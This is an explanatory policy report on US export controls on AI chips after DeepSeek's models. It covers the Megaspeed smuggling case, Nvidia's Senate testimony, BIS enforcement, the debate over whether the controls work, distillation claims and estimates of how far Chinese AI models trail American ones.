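Nine months later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded the point before the Senate Banking Committee. He was there because of a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out AI computing. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations interview with the think tank's Chris McGuire, describes how Megaspeed started. In October 2023 the Commerce Department blocked sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later a new Singaporean entity took over Megaspeed, and four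 days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then signed up Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips, which suppliers shipped without a licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

Huang testified that he learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). McGuire said Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers.

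According to Reuters' *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang got entangled* (2026), The New York Times revealed the investigation in October 2025, along with Jensen Huang's social contact with Alice Huang, an executive linked to Megaspeed who is not related to him. US officials suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. The Information's *Everything That Led to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Return* reports that he resigned on 12 November 2026 after acknowledging an affair with her, and that the board reinstated him 11 days later. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told senators that he had not believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential information.

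On the day of his return, the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Megaspeed*, 2026). The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) pointed out that the rule does not say any diversion took place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

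At the hearing on 3 December, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said Nvidia had not knowingly sold to smugglers and could not control what happened to its chips further down the supply chain. Senators asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire called Huang's answers "evasive and noncommittal". Lutnick is due before the same committee on 17 December, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026).

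Huang's admission supports ARI's general claims about smuggling but does not concern DeepSeek, and the Megaspeed affair is partly about gaps in the rules. If people in China controlled the company, suppliers needed a licence to ship to it, and someone should have stopped them from shipping without one. But the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also complained of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix's transcript. The rules allowed much of this until BIS's rule of 16 November, which also introduced a licence requirement for AI chip exports to those three countries, Indonesia and Brazil.

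### What BIS can enforce

BIS has few resources for enforcement. CNAS found that BIS's enforcement budget, about $55 million a year, had fallen in real terms even as the government gave it far more to do after 2022. By comparison, smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases. Senate investigators concluded in 2024 that BIS lacked the resources to enforce its chip controls properly. For the 2026 fiscal year, the White House asked Congress for $313 million for the whole bureau, up from $191 million, a 64% increase by CNAS's calculation, but Congress granted a 23% increase. CNAS had argued that the full increase would probably pay for itself, since several of the 2024 smuggling cases could each have brought penalties of more than $200 million.

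BIS finds smugglers through trade data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and visits to foreign buyers. Feldgoise told Tavenner that these methods catch smugglers but are not keeping up. Members of Congress want to add location verification, which would regularly check that a chip is still where its buyer said it would be. Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues assessed five kinds of check, from video inspections to satellite positioning, and found that only physical inspections and "ping-based" checks were good enough.

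In a ping-based check, trusted servers send a signal to the chip and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than about 1,500 km away. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because ordinary network delays can cause it as well as distance. The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. They still recommended following up with inspections, because pings have serious limitations.

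Location checks would give BIS leads and make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise said nobody could know how much smuggling they would deter. They also would not show who is using a chip remotely, and they would not have affected V3 if DeepSeek bought its H800s lawfully, because those chips were where Nvidia had meant them to go.

The Chip Security Act would require location verification, but it was still a proposal when Tavenner wrote on 30 October 2026. On 5 December, McGuire expected Congress to pass by the end of the year three measures strengthening export controls, including the AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts.

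## How else was DeepSeek's success read?

Within ten days of R1's release, some commentators had cited it as a reason to loosen chip controls and others as a reason to tighten them. They mostly agreed on what DeepSeek had built, but disagreed about how much a chip shortage had held the company back and whether export controls could ever have prevented a single good model.

### Did the controls backfire?

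Brookings' commentary *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (29 January 2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI. American labs had so many chips that they felt little pressure to use them efficiently, while DeepSeek's engineers had fewer and so worked on cheaper ways to train. The commentary predicted that China would eventually make leading chips and then have both the hardware and the better methods, while American companies would have lost sales. It recommended that Washington rely on domestic investment and innovation-friendly regulation instead of "tripping up rivals". Brookings discloses that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are among its donors, and says that donations did not influence the piece.

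Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University also thought that the chip shortage had forced DeepSeek to train more efficiently. He said that history shows it is "impossible to bottle up a general-purpose technology" (Hotham 2025, *DeepSeek's 'Sputnik moment' exposes holes in US chip curbs*). This is a weaker claim than Brookings', since controls can fail to stop China without helping it.

The argument about scarcity is partly right. DeepSeek's engineers designed V3's training around the H800's slow links, and even Sheehan, who defended the controls in a Carnegie discussion, called the company's efficiency a likely knock-on effect of them. But every AI company wants to get more out of its chips, because that saves money. Gregory Allen of CSIS pointed out that High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, was obsessed with efficient computing before the controls existed. RAND added that if scarcity produced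 better research, start-ups with few chips would lead in AI, rather than the companies that had spent more than $500 billion on chips.

DeepSeek also published its methods, so an American lab with ten times as many chips can apply them to all of its chips. Chip scarcity may therefore have led to useful inventions without giving China a lasting advantage.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not think the controls had helped him. In July 2024 he said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. CSIS interpreted this as the penalty for using H800s instead of H100s.

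The supply argument that ARI later made about the H20 weakens the point about lost sales, because Nvidia can sell its chips to other customers while they are scarce. If supply ever catches up with demand, the lost sales will be a real cost.

### Do the controls just need time?

The policy researcher Dean Ball, Sheehan and Winter-Levy at Carnegie, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all defended the controls within days of each other. They argued that the controls take time to work. DeepSeek had stocked up on chips like the H800 while they were legal, and American companies had only just begun to install Blackwell chips. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*, therefore thought the gap between the United States and China could widen again.

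Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, tried to show that V3 was also less of a breakthrough than it looked. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. V3 came roughly a year after comparable American models and was, in his view, about a factor of two worse on the curve that relates spending to performance. A model eight times cheaper than its American predecessors would then be normal progress:

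4 (a year of falling costs) × 2 (lower quality) = 8

$5.6 million × 8 ≈ $45 million

He put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, at "a few $10M's", which is consistent with that. But the fourfold figure is a guess, and the quality adjustment is his own judgement. He also declined to give Sonnet's exact cost.

Amodei argued that R1 was cheap because reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new. Spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 still brought huge gains, so several companies could afford to compete. He expected this "crossover point" to pass quickly as companies began spending hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. He also expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. A country might smuggle in $1 billion worth of chips unnoticed, but it would struggle to hide $100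 billion worth. He concluded that only well-enforced controls could keep China from matching the United States, and he wanted them to cover the H20 as well.

Ball and the Carnegie researchers put more weight on how widely a country can use AI. Ball wrote that the controls could deny China the computing power to serve good models to hundreds of millions of people, which he thought was the source of the economic and military benefits. He thought they were never likely to stop one Chinese company from reaching a particular score. DeepSeek's experience gives some support to his view. When its app became popular, the service suffered outages and the company stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought a shortage of chips was far more likely.

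Amodei has an interest here because Anthropic sells models that compete with DeepSeek's free ones and needs the same scarce chips. That is a reason to be careful with the figures only he can supply, though Ball and the Carnegie researchers, who don't run AI companies, reached similar conclusions.

A bigger weakness is that the argument fits almost any result, since poor Chinese models can be taken as evidence that the controls are working and good ones as a sign that they have not had time to work. Sheehan and Winter-Levy did concede that R1 cast doubt on the "most optimistic theory", in which controls stop China from training any highly capable model. They also came close to setting a deadline, saying that the controls had only begun to have a real effect in October 2023 and that the gap could reopen as American companies put the new chips to use. If Chinese models were still keeping up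 after two years of Blackwell chips, it would be hard to keep attributing that to the delay in the controls' effect.

The claim about widespread use is harder to test, because benchmarks do not measure how many people a country's AI companies can serve. Defenders of the controls can also argue, with some justification, that the government never applied them in full, given the smuggling and the decisions to allow H20 and H200 sales.

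### Was the rule at fault?

On 3 February 2025 Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Howard Lutnick, who was awaiting confirmation as Commerce Secretary. Their letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, called DeepSeek "an export control failure". They blamed the loophole that let Nvidia sell the H800, and accused Nvidia and other chipmakers of lobbying to keep it open for over a year. They asked Lutnick to:

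- strengthen the AI Diffusion Framework;
- restrict the H20 and similar chips;
- clamp down on smuggling, with rules that make sellers check who their customers are;
- put the Chinese memory maker CXMT on the Entity List.

They also asked him to protect BIS from industry influence, for instance by hiring senior staff who had never worked for the industry or its lobbyists.

RAND and CSIS also blamed the 2022 rule and the delay in fixing it, though they said less about lobbying. RAND gave high-bandwidth memory as a second example. Reports that Washington planned to restrict it emerged in July 2024, but the restrictions did not arrive until December. By then China had probably stockpiled enough to keep making AI chips for some time.

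ARI wanted most of the same things as Warren and Hawley but had a different view of what had gone wrong. Carson, ARI's president, spoke of leaks and intermediary countries, which suggests that the government should catch more people breaking the rules. Warren and Hawley also complained about H100s reaching China through "shady brokers", but their main example was the H800, which was legal to sell.

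This reading fits the evidence on V3 better than the others do. But Nvidia answered the first rule with the H800 and the second with the H20, and any new threshold would encourage it to design another chip just below the limit. BIS can keep changing the threshold, but it will usually be reacting to a chip Nvidia already sells. A better rule also would not have stopped DeepSeek's researchers from finding the training method behind R1, since discovery, as Ball put it, "can be neither export controlled nor monopolized".

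### Did DeepSeek copy American models?

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and the House Select Committee on China attributed part of DeepSeek's success to distillation. On 29 January OpenAI told the New York Times that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models".

The best-known public evidence of distillation was that DeepSeek's model often identified itself as ChatGPT when users asked what it was. CSIS considered the evidence "quite strong", and Ball also thought distillation likely. But the model could have learned to do this without deliberate distillation, because the web contains a lot of text that ChatGPT wrote. DeepSeek gave this explanation in its updated R1 preprint. It said that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that it had not included them deliberately.

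Distillation explains V3 better than it explains R1. OpenAI hid o1's long reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply collect that reasoning and train on it, and relied on reinforcement learning instead. But because R1 started from V3's base model, any benefit that V3 got from OpenAI's models would have carried over to R1.

Stopping distillation requires different tools from stopping chip smuggling. AI companies can look for and block suspicious accounts, and governments can penalise companies that use them. Legal action is less promising. CSIS noted that distilling a model without permission would breach OpenAI's terms of service, but doubted that an American court judgment would have much effect on a Chinese company. It compared the worst case to a drug industry without patents, where products are expensive to develop but cheap to copy. Companies might then stop paying for the research.

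In September 2026, three US security agencies went further than the White House had in its April accusation and named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, according to The Next Web. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, Reuters reported. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

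### Should America just move faster?

Adam Thierer (2025) of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee in April 2025 that he was "stunned" by how fast China had caught up. He pointed out that Alibaba, Tencent and the start-up Manus had all released impressive systems within two months of R1. He argued that, with so many capable Chinese companies, the United States could not contain Chinese AI with "analog era trade restrictions and export controls" and had to stay ahead by innovating.

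His eight-point programme included support for open-source AI, more energy, recruiting foreign talent and a national framework to override or pause almost 1,000 state and local AI proposals. That framework put him at odds with ARI, which later helped state lawmakers resist such an override.

Most of the programme could go ahead with or without chip controls. Ball, for example, supported the controls and also warned against a patchwork of state laws. R1 is not good evidence for lighter regulation, because DeepSeek built it under stricter rules than any American company faced. Sheehan and Winter-Levy describe China's AI regulations as far more burdensome than anything in the United States. But they add that Beijing relaxed its approach after ChatGPT appeared and that DeepSeek emerged in that period, which gives Thierer's argument some support.

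### How far behind were Chinese models in late 2026?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by counting the days between a model's release and the first day a rival had reached the same level on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. R1 was 130 days behind the best public American models when DeepSeek released it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December its lag had grown to 93 days, as any model's lag does until a better one replaces it.

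The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated a larger gap. It tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro that April and put it about eight months behind. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked only two months behind. CAISI used nine benchmarks, two of them non-public, and committed to the list before it saw the results. V4 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mathematics but did much worse elsewhere, scoring 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on a non-public software test and 46% against its 79% on a set of abstract puzzles.

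CAISI also combined the results into one score for each model, by a method that psychologists use to compare students who sit different exams. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times better:

3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5

CAISI, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department, so it is not a disinterested judge of Chinese AI. But independent researchers have found the same pattern. *How far behind are open models?* put open-weight models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, even unintentionally, which raises its scores on them. Epoch AI, a research institute, found an average gap of four months in 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by its researcher Barry, found a wider gap in hacking and cybersecurity.

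| Source | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | R1, January 2025 | 130 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Best open-weight model, cyber tasks | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |

Most of these studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is only roughly the same as comparing China with the United States. They also leave out unreleased models.

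Whether the gap has grown or shrunk since R1 depends on the measure. *How far behind are open models?* found that it was smallest around R1's release. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, using a different index, found that it had peaked at nearly ten months with V3, a few weeks before R1, and had since fallen to between two and three and a half months. R1 was so much better than V3 that the answer depends largely on which of the two models the comparison starts from.

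### How the predictions turned out

Amodei expected the period in which several companies could build good reasoning models to end quickly, but by late 2026 Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, were all releasing strong models. CAISI (2025) had already noted the growing number of Chinese companies near the frontier. Ball and the Carnegie researchers thought the gap between the best US and Chinese models might widen as Blackwell chips spread, but there is no clear evidence that it did. Their argument about widespread use may still be right, because the size of that gap is little evidence for or against it.

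Brookings' prediction depended on Chinese chips, and DeepSeek's experience with them has been discouraging for China. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi that his worries about the country's chip supply had eased, according to CSIS. In August the Financial Times reported that the Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips for R1's successor. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference, which is less demanding. If the later allegations about smuggled Blackwells are true, DeepSeek was still taking legal risks to get American hardware a year after R1.

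DeepSeek has stayed efficient, as Brookings would have expected. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, though the comparison uses the prices companies charge, which may not reflect their costs.

Distillation should keep Chinese models close behind American ones without letting them overtake, because a company cannot copy a model that does not exist yet. Chinese models have roughly followed that pattern, but ordinary catching up would look much the same. The skills they lack may be better evidence of distillation. In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes reported that Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model, was far behind on hacking tasks (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). It scored 32.2% on a test of writing exploits for Chrome's code, against an average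 of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder, which suggested distillation as a possible reason. American companies try to stop their public models from giving dangerous hacking help, so training on those models' answers would provide few good examples of hacking. Moonshot may also have put less work into hacking.

Thierer was right that containment would not keep Chinese companies from getting close to the frontier of AI. But he was too pessimistic about the American lead, which survived even though the fight over state AI laws was still going on in the summer of 2026.
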